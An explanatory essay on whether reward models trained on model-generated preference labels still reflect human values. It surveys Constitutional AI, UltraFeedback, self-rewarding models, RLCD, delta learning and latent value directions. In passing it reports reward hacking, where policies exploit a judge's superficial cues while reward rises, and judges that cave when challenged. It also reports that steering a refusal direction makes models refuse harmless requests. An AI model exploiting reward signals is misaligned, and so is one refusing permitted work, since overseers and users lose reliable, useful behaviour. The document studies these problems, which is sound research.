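# Can reward models trained on generated preferences still encode human values?

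## What would it mean for a reward model to encode human values?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label marking one answer as better, until the answers labeled better tend to score higher. The score can then replace human judgment where asking a person would take too long or cost too much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of fitting language models to what people want, relies on this substitution.

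The word "human" in "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) is now only partly accurate. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that many teams new to the field use labels from another language model instead. The balance between human and machine labels in the latest models is unknown. To "encode human values" can mean several different things, and whether a reward model trained on machine labels still does so depends on which is meant.

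### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, because comparing is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One comparison in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The person preferred the second answer.

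A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.0 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives it about 88%. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so scores of 5 and 4 are equivalent to scores of −2 and −3, and a score on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good in any absolute sense.

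Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the loss for each comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the network already scores A above B by 1.0. If the label also favours A, the loss is 0.31 and the network changes little. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.31 and a much larger update pushes the two scores towards each other. The formula doesn't depend on who supplied the label, so developers can replace a physician's considered verdict with a language model's guess without changing the rest of the pipeline.

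The network is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The trained model has several uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy's objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy is more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to select good answers for further training.

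### Writer, labeller, starting model

An elicited preference is a comparison between two answers that a person labeled after seeing both. In a generated preference, the label, or both the answers and the label, came from a model or from a procedure that fixes the winner in advance, such as always ranking an answer written with an instruction in view above one written without it. The distinction concerns only the label, and a model can contribute to the data in other ways.

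A model can write the candidate answers. This is the normal arrangement even when every label is human, and both answers about the South African president were produced this way. Developers choose it deliberately. Models differ in how they phrase things, and Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the policy itself or a closely related model. The drawback is that people can only choose between the answers they are given. A label records that one answer was better than the other, but both may be poor. If neither answer ever shows tact, human labels can't teach a reward model how much people value it.

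A model can also be the labeller that says which answer is better, often called an LLM judge. And it can be the starting model, the pretrained network from which the reward model is fine-tuned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) compared ten openly available reward models and found that those built on Llama, Meta's model family, favoured words to do with "agency", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion". The difference persisted when the preference data and the fine-tuning procedure were identical. So even a reward model trained only on human labels contains something that its labellers did not put there. The sensible comparison is therefore between more and less machine influence, since no purely human baseline exists.

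### Four senses of "encodes human values"

The weakest claim is about *prediction*, meaning that the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose when it compares two answers it wasn't trained on. Most benchmarks measure this. Predicting people's choices is an achievement, but the scores are hard to interpret because people often disagree with each other. On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time, so a reward model can't reasonably score 95% on that kind of data.

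A more demanding claim is that the model favours the better answer because of the features that make it better in people's eyes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that makes the right choice for the wrong reason. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A is sympathetic and offers three pieces of advice as a bulleted list. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judging model picks A, as a person would, but its reason is that bullet points are easier to scan. This counts as a success on a benchmark, but we should expect the same model to choose a cold bulleted list over a kind paragraph.

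The judge in that example is a generative reward model. Unlike the scoring kind, it writes out an argument before its verdict, so its stated reasons can be inspected. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those written by human experts. In one case, the task was to write advertisements for a product called Tips, within 100 characters. The experts listed four points, including that one answer left out the product's name and broke the length limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that the experts chose, but o3 matched three of the four points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji and gave credit for a heading that said "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

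A reward model that compares two responses can easily reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, because there are only two verdicts and random guessing is right about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where the space of possible answers is so large that bad reasoning rarely leads to the correct one.

Evidence of this sort is limited because a written reason may not be what produced the verdict, and an ordinary reward model writes no reasons at all. A behavioural test may work better for both kinds of model. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a series of a user's choices in which a value always appeared with a surface feature. For example, the user always chose the option that avoided harm, and that option was always written in formal language. The researchers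 then split the pair, offering one option that avoided harm in informal language and another that served a different value in formal language. On average, nine models followed the original value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These were language models reading examples in a prompt, and fine-tuned reward models may behave differently, but the same design can be used to test them directly.

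People can also miss a human value in a set of scores because they used the wrong measure to look for it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they cared about in AI answers with the answers they rated highly. The two were almost unrelated under text measures that the researchers had designed, but positively related under measures built from how other participants perceived the answers.

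The claim about *range* is that the reward model represents how people differ, not only their average. The Bradley-Terry model makes this hard because it reduces the preference between two responses to a single gap in reward. If 60% of choices go to A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whether everyone is mildly inclined towards A or 60% of people insist on A and the rest find it unacceptable. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore asks in its subtitle whose opinions reward models reward.

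The most demanding claim is *robustness*, meaning that the scores still track human judgment after a policy has been optimised against them. Lai and colleagues took two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one, 87.9% and 88.5% on another, 65.2% and 65.1% on the last) and trained the same policy with each. The reward rose steadily both times, but the policy kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B, its average performance collapsed. RRM-32B also had more bad reasons behind its good verdicts, 59% against 40% on HelpSteer3, a set of human expert preferences. That fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever superficial cue the judge relies on, though two models are weak evidence for it. The measure of bad reasons may also be biased, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons, decided whether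 each judge's reasons matched them, and came out with the fewest bad reasons of any model tested.

Either way, equally accurate reward models were not necessarily equally useful. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train the model to classify correctly and hope this leads to a better policy.

These senses are only roughly ordered from weak to strong. A reward model might hold up well under optimisation as a record of majority taste and still have no range. This matters for generated preferences because evidence for one sense is not evidence for the others. If a model labeller agrees with people on most comparisons, that is evidence that it predicts their preferences, but the other senses have to be tested separately.

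### What a label is supposed to contribute

So far, we have treated the human label as the standard to match. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for doing so, and how well a generated label can replace a human one depends heavily on which reason we accept.

On the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they mostly turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a designer thinks an annotator got a case wrong, the designer can overrule the annotator. Generated labels can do nearly everything this role requires. Designers can write down their principles, have a model apply them, and check a sample. They cannot fully control how the model interprets those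 principles, though, because its sense of "harmful" or "respectful" comes from the text it was pretrained on.

On the *evidence* model, a judgment counts because it is evidence about something beyond the designers' wishes, which may be a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A label from a reliable AI model is evidence too, but collecting more labels from that model adds less than collecting them from more people. Adding annotators helps when their mistakes are at least partly independent, and labels from a single model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

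Alternatively, the judgment is evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Coyne notes that an annotator can provide this evidence either by being good at detecting community opinion or by belonging to a representative sample of the community. A model can only detect opinion, and the only way to establish that it does so well is to ask the community. The credibility of generated labels therefore depends on labels elicited from people.

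On the *authority* model, a judgment counts because of who gives it. Annotators act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and their decision gives developers a reason to act even if it doesn't reflect any independent truth. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election, provided that the annotators are a random or representative selection of the population and the developers have agreed to be bound by their decision. A language model doesn't meet the first condition, because it belongs to no population and represents nobody.

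A model labeller can still carry out instructions from people who do have standing. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the constitution, the written principles that the labeller applies, so the labels extend that group's judgment. In the ordinary version, the company writes the principles, and Coyne allows that the model may supply authority "in some sense", depending on what it draws on from pretraining. That seems hard to defend under Coyne's own conditions, because nobody selected the writers of the pretraining text to be representative or agreed to be governed by them.

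Confusing these roles carries a practical risk, which Coyne calls misattribution. A developer could advertise a system as reflecting the public's judgment while keeping the real decisions in-house, so that responsibility for harm appears to lie elsewhere. A clear case would be a company that wrote its own constitution, generated the labels from it and then described the result as "human preferences".

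### Are human preferences a standard at all?

An obvious objection is that this gives elicited preferences too much credit. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of two decades of research, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often have no settled preference to report. They construct one when asked, and how they are asked affects the result. In one study, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Asked to choose, the gamblers split about evenly, but 87% of those who chose the first bet set a higher minimum selling price for the second. Economists repeated the experiment with better incentives and tighter controls, expecting the effect to vanish, but it mostly persisted. In a later collection, also titled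 *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic present the view that people often construct preferences when asked as one of the main themes of three decades of research on decisions.

Preference data has a similar problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. More worryingly, in a second dataset, about harmful requests, the less consistent annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average. Because these errors lean in one direction, collecting more labels would not cancel them out.

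In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants chose between AI answers and then explained their choices, but on some trials the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected with reasons taken from its text. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because failing to notice a swap afterwards does not show that the original choice was arbitrary, and some of the explanations still described the answer the person had actually chosen.

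The objection applies to some choices more than others. Slovic limits it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and reports that preference reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better than the other. The objection is strongest for value-laden questions, which are mostly what people mean when they talk about "human values".

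A model's labels are not necessarily a better standard. Wu also ran the swap on fifteen model judges, and nine almost always objected when told calmly that they had preferred the other answer. Much of this depended on seeing their earlier reasoning. When that reasoning was removed, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false reports, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but challenged it, the typical judge abandoned it about 91% of the time.

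Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test but still measure something other than what the designers intended. The same is true of a model labeller. Constructed preferences are a reason to ask people repeatedly, with reworded questions, and to expect imperfect agreement from any reward model. They don't show whether a given model labeller agrees with the judgments people do hold steadily, which can only be tested against those people's answers.

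## How does a model produce preference labels, and why might they carry human values?

When a model or a fixed procedure supplies the labels, people still make decisions beforehand, when they write principles, scoring guides or prompts. A few pages of their text then govern hundreds of thousands of comparisons that nobody reads.

### Labelling under a constitution

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant at the AI company Anthropic harmless without collecting human labels about harm. They started with an assistant they had trained on human judgments of helpfulness, which would help with almost anything. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite it, and in the new answer it called hacking an invasion of privacy.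 They fine-tuned a pretrained model on many such revisions, and this model became the writer.

The writer gives two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model, usually one with no training beyond pretraining, receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers take the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words and rescale them to add up to one. If the model gives 0.60 to (A) and 0.15 to (B), the label is 80% for A, and the reward model learns to match that 80% instead of treating the label as 100% for A. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the scores more robust.

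In another version, the labeller reasoned in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. This limit is drastic, since a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.41. The labels still recorded which answer was better, but hardly anything about how much better.

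The final reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also wrote the worked examples that the labeller saw, and crowdworkers compared the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues say they arrived at the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". When some policies became too accusatory, they rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, so their own judgments of the outputs also shaped the labeller's instructions.

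The researchers used generated labels partly because they were dissatisfied with human ones. Crowdworkers in the company's earlier project had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused to discuss anything controversial. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its objections. They therefore intended the generated labels to differ from those elicited from crowdworkers, as Coyne's extension model allows, so when a model's label differs from a crowdworker's, the model's label isn't necessarily wrong.

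Anthropic still uses this approach in a changed form. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Its Claude models use the document to make several kinds of training data for later versions, including "rankings of possible responses". The announcement gives no figure for how much of the preference data comes from these rankings. Models now have some part in writing the principles too, since *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Such a document leaves the labeller more to interpret, because deciding how a whole account of good character applies to two answers is a broader task than choosing the less harmful one.

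### Scoring by a strong model

A scoring guide can take the place of a constitution. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then saw all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written guide to what each score meant. It had to give a reason for every score. Developers average the four scores for each answer and turn the averages into comparisons, for instance by pairing the top answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, as Lambert describes.

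People chose the four qualities, described the scores and decided that all four qualities should count equally. With equal weights, an answer with marks of 5, 2, 4 and 5 averages 4.0, the same as an answer with 4 throughout, even though the 2 was for truthfulness. Anyone who thinks a falsehood should lower the average more needs different weights, because more careful marking by GPT-4 won't change them.

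GPT-4 produced every judgment of the individual answers. OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback, so some of the human judgment in these labels came from annotators who had worked on other answers for another purpose.

Cui and colleagues chose the size of the pool so that it could include both weak and strong models from the same family. The same style then appeared in both good and bad answers. If one family had always written the better answers, a reward model could have learned to recognise that family's style and ignore quality.

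### Self-labelling

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did without the outside judge. Their model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote answers, scored them and trained on the resulting comparisons, for three rounds. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without building a separate reward model. The policy then contains an implicit reward model. Its reward for an answer y is

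r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model it started as, and β controls how strongly training holds the two together. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more probable than it was before.

People supply the scoring instructions. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a set that awards one point for a relevant response, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, and so on up to five. Those three points concern relevance and completeness, so a confident but false answer could earn all of them. In the same paper, the researchers used scores from a larger Llama model to prepare a self-rewarding model to judge answers, and kept only the scores that ranked the already preferred answer first. So a model that labels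 its own answers may have learned to judge from labels it didn't produce.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) removes even the instructions and analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β is 1. A round of training that fits this reward perfectly squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, so the probability of the more likely answer rises to 69%. Training has made the model's usual answers more likely, which is an improvement only if those answers were good. Written instructions add something only if they make the model rank answers in a different order from their existing probabilities.

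### Fixing the winner in advance

Small models often judge badly, especially when two answers are similar. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both answers went along with it, but the labeller, LLaMA-7B, still favoured one by 58% to 42%. A reward model would have learned from that difference as though one answer were better.

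Yang and colleagues make the answers differ deliberately by writing two nearly identical versions of a prompt, one with a note in brackets asking for a harmless response and the other with a note asking for a harmful one. The same model answers both, and the answer to the "harmless" version is automatically labelled as better, without anyone checking that it is less harmful. The researchers wrote 16 pairs of such notes for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They kept the wording of each pair similar so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended quality. Lambert gives a simpler use of the idea, in which a model writes a poem about a goldfish with and without the instruction to start every sentence with "g". The developer then attaches both poems to the prompt that includes the instruction and marks the poem written with it as better.

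For a weak model, this worked much better than judging, because the model could write a bad answer on request but often could not identify one afterwards. When LLaMA-7B relabelled the same pairs, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original, automatic labels over the one trained on the new labels in 86% of harmlessness tests. With LLaMA-30B as the source of the data, the figure was 55% for harmlessness and slightly below half for helpfulness.

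*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) also does away with the prompts. The researchers had a model with 3 billion parameters and a sibling with 1.5 billion answer the same questions, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. These pairs replaced the data in Tülu 3, an open training recipe that used much larger models to write answers and about $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 standard benchmarks, even though the preferred answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

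In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. Training on comparisons can therefore move a model in the preferred direction far past both of the answers compared. More headings counted as "better" by definition in this experiment, but most human values can be taken too far, and a preference label doesn't show where that point is.

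The human contribution to delta learning is the belief that larger models write better answers, which rests mostly on benchmark results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the method often did worse than training on data from many models ranked by a judge. When used to train a small OLMo 2 model, the judged data raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from delta learning's fixed pairs of models left the score nearly unchanged (−0.14).

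Their explanation is that a fixed pair makes style predict the label. If a feature appears in a share p_c of the preferred model's answers and p_r of the other model's, someone who sees only that feature can pick the winner with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. You could then pick the winner 75% of the time by checking for bullet points, regardless of their content. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

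Developers of full-scale models use the method anyway, alongside other data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes combining such pairs with pairs judged by GPT because the two sources improved different abilities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model contained 125,000 pairs of each kind.

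### What can the label hold if nobody judged the pair?

When the winner depends only on who wrote the answer, we can work out exactly what a perfect reward model would learn. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the preferred writer produces answer y, and p_R(y) the probability that the other writer does. Someone shown A and B without their labels should believe that A is the winner with probability

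p_C(A) p_R(B) / [p_C(A) p_R(B) + p_C(B) p_R(A)].

This equals sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) if r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). Blank and colleagues use this result to study how a tendency to give in to users passes through such data. The reward measures how much more typical an answer is of writer C than of writer R. In RLCD, both writers are the same model under different prompts, so the reward measures how strongly the answer suggests that the prompt said "harmless". Whether this reflects a human value depends on what the model learned to associate with that word.

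Processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. If human values reach a model's preference labels only through the model's weights and the written principles, the labels can't contain more information about those values than the weights and principles do. The principles are very short, and Bai and colleagues remark on how few bits of information they involve. Nearly everything specific in the labels must therefore come from what the model learned before it started labelling.

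It is easy to see how GPT-4's labels could help a weaker model, because GPT-4 may have learned things that the weaker model did not. It is much harder to see why a model's judgments of its own answers would help. If the model already represented what was harmful, we have to explain why it wrote harmful answers; otherwise, we have to explain why its judgments would be useful.

### Values as directions

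Bai and colleagues gave the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to training on a model's labels. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining on a vast amount of human text leaves a model with information about human values that it mostly doesn't use when it writes. According to this "latent value hypothesis", a constitution gets the model to use that information when it makes judgments, and training on those judgments gets it to use the information when it writes.

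The hypothesis comes with a simple mathematical model. When a network processes a prompt x and an answer y, it computes a long list of numbers, h, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that three things depend on h in a linear way, each through its own direction in that space:

- how good the answer truly is: S = ⟨h, v*⟩ + noise
- how likely the model is to write it: log P(y|x) = ⟨h, w⟩ + a term that depends only on x
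- how the model judges under a constitution c: P(A beats B) = sigmoid(⟨h_A, v_c⟩ − ⟨h_B, v_c⟩).

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and zero if they are at right angles. The formula for judging is the Bradley-Terry model with ⟨h, v_c⟩ as the score, so a reward model that fits the generated labels perfectly has learned the direction v_c, and has learned human values only to the extent that v_c resembles v*.

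Training the policy on those labels moves its writing direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β. If λ is small, the average quality of its answers changes by approximately

λ⟨Σv_c, v*⟩,

where Σ describes how the original model's answers vary. Variation matters because training shifts a policy among answers that it sometimes gives. If all of its answers were equally rude, preferring polite ones would change nothing. When the answers vary equally in every direction, the condition for improvement is just ⟨v_c, v*⟩ > 0, meaning that the constitution's direction has to point at least slightly towards true values.

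Young illustrates this in two dimensions. True safety is the direction v* = (1, 0). The model's writing direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), and its alignment with safety is only 0.10 because most pretraining text has nothing to do with values. The constitution's direction, v_c = (0.95, 0.31), has an alignment of 0.95. With λ = 1, adding v_c to w gives (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) after rescaling to length one. Alignment with safety rises from 0.10 to 0.63, although the model has learned no new facts. If a bad constitution elicits the direction (−0.8, 0.6) instead, alignment falls from 0.10 to −0.40 and the policy favours unsafe answers.

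The model also implies a limit on how much a labeller can improve on random choice. Let ρ be the correlation between true quality S and the part of it that the representation captures, ⟨h, v*⟩. A perfect judge who picks the better of two answers gains σ_S/√π over choosing at random, where σ_S is the standard deviation of quality. Even under the best possible constitution, a model labeller gains only ρ times as much, a shortfall of (1 − ρ)σ_S/√π. With ρ = 0.8, the labeller misses a fifth of the possible gain, and generating more labels wouldn't recover any of it. Young connects this with experiments in which larger labellers produced better policies. But larger models also follow instructions better, which would have the same effect even if they represented values no differently. The appendix adds that a model might represent a value perfectly even though no constitution could elicit it.

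On this account, generated labels should work well for distinctions that people often write about, such as whether a remark is abusive, but should fail for new ethical problems, local norms and values that have changed since pretraining. Young recommends human feedback for these cases.

### Does a constitution point in the right direction?

The example works because it assumes that v_c is almost the same as v*. Young reasons that their alignment should be close to 1 because a constitution prompts the model directly about values, but doesn't measure it. Repeating the calculation with 0.3 instead of 0.95 gives an alignment of only 0.20 after training. Young also concedes that the elicited direction may be a proxy that satisfies the prompt without reflecting true values.

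If representations follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and we ignore noise, a labeller with alignment a picks the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(a)/π. An alignment of 0.95 therefore gives about 90% accuracy, and 0.7 gives about 75%. Measured agreement with people varies widely by task and model. It fell below chance in one case, where Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels and it favoured the answer people preferred only 35.6% of the time. Random errors can only pull agreement towards 50%, so the disagreement must have been partly systematic. The cause may have been the small labeller, or partly the human labels, which came from the earlier project in which crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers.

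The same experiments complicate the idea that models judge better than they write. LLaMA-7B produced more useful labels when prompted to write harmless and harmful answers than when it judged answers. This suggests that explicitly mentioning a value in the prompt matters more than the act of judging. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the writing prompts might also elicit stored information about values.

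Young's condition also doesn't require the constitution to be better than the model's ordinary behavior. Suppose the writing direction is already perfect, w = (1, 0), and the constitution's is a mediocre (0.5, 0.87). This still counts as an improvement under the condition, because the policy becomes more selective and its average safety rises. But the alignment of its direction falls from 1 to about 0.87, and the policy now also pursues something unrelated to safety. A developer who tracked only average safety would miss this change.

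Values with an ideal amount, such as formality, are a harder problem, and Young calls this a genuine limitation. An answer can be too formal or not formal enough, so no single direction is better for every answer. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained policies for too long and the policies responded to most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Reassurance is a human value, but these policies gave too much of it. Young also warns that a constitution that emphasises "not being preachy" could accidentally elicit a harmful direction. One of the original 16 principles told the labeller to avoid preachy responses, and the researchers thought such wording improved the results. We can't tell from a principle's text whether it will improve the results or elicit a harmful direction.

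Each value has its own direction, and a constitution improves several values at once only if its direction has a positive inner product with each of theirs. For two values separated by an angle θ, if answers vary equally in every direction, the directions that improve both span 180° − θ. If helpfulness and harmlessness were 60° apart, that range would be 120°, but at 150° apart it would be only 30°, and most constitutions would improve one at the expense of the other. Whoever writes the constitution would then have to decide which value to favor, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

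There is reasonable evidence that models represent value-related distinctions. Young cites Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction was present before safety training. But refusal is a behaviour, and a model can refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm.

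More recent experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal numbers. *Model vs. User* (2026) trained probes for ten basic human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, and the probes' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the labelled values. High accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In *GYROval* (2026), a probe for one cultural value in Google's Gemma was 96.7% accurate, but always guessing the more common label would have been 90% accurate. For another value, the margin over guessing was a more convincing 30 percentage points.

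A probe may also find the direction that best separates two sets of examples, while the network relies on a different one when it judges. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared five ways of extracting value directions from the same labelled data, and some of them gave nearly perpendicular directions. *BACH-V* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model uses what the probe finds, because suppressing a value's representation changed the model's decisions. But it validated its probes against ratings from leading language models. That shows that models agree about values, which we would expect of systems trained on similar text whether or not people agree with them.

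*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tests whether the side effects of training a model on one value can be predicted in advance. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on 49 of them one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed behaviour on the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between directions in the model's internal activations predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45 against a possible maximum of about 0.89.

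This supports Young's view that values are directions that training moves along. It also undermines the assumption that a well-worded constitution will elicit the right direction, since the wording of a value was such a poor predictor of what training on it would do. Liu and colleagues computed their directions from examples the base model wrote, and a language model scored the behaviour, so the study measures how values relate to one another in models. The argument depends on the angle between the direction a constitution elicits in a labeller and one fitted to people's ratings of the same answers, and none of these experiments measures that angle.

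## Does multiplying human labels in embedding space preserve them?

A developer with only a thousand human comparisons can get more training data without asking a model for labels, by making slightly altered copies of the comparisons and giving each copy the label that a person gave the original. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) does this without generating new text. Its method, LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis), alters the numbers with which a language model represents an answer. This latent synthesis seems more faithful to people than a model labeller because every label comes from a human choice, although people haven't judged the altered answers and can't, since those answers exist only as numbers.

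### How LENS makes a copy

LENS runs a prompt and an answer together through a language model and takes the model's final internal state as the answer's embedding. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each comparison gives two embeddings, e⁺ for the preferred answer and e⁻ for the rejected one.

Changing the 4,096 numbers at random would mostly give combinations that no real answer has. LENS therefore uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of small networks that learn what plausible embeddings look like. The encoder compresses an embedding into 16 bell curves, each with its own mean and spread. The decoder takes one number drawn from each curve and tries to rebuild the original embedding. For each embedding, training minimises

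reconstruction error + β × (divergence of the curves from a standard bell curve),

where the standard curve has mean 0 and variance 1. The second part keeps the compressed embeddings close together, so that a point near a real one also decodes into something plausible. Tao and colleagues add a term that rewards distance between the curves for the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison, which pushes the two groups apart. A small weight on this term helped, but larger weights made the results worse, perhaps because the copies became too easy to tell apart.

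To make a copy, LENS adds random noise to each of the 16 numbers, keeps the candidates most likely under the learned curves, and decodes them into new embeddings. The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the standard curve's. A small two-layer network then learns to score embeddings by training on the originals and copies together, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The encoder uses different final layers for preferred and rejected answers, so it would generally turn the same embedding into two different results depending on the label. Some of the separation between the groups may therefore come from the labels rather than the answers. A reward model couldn't use that part of the separation, because the new answers it scores have no labels.

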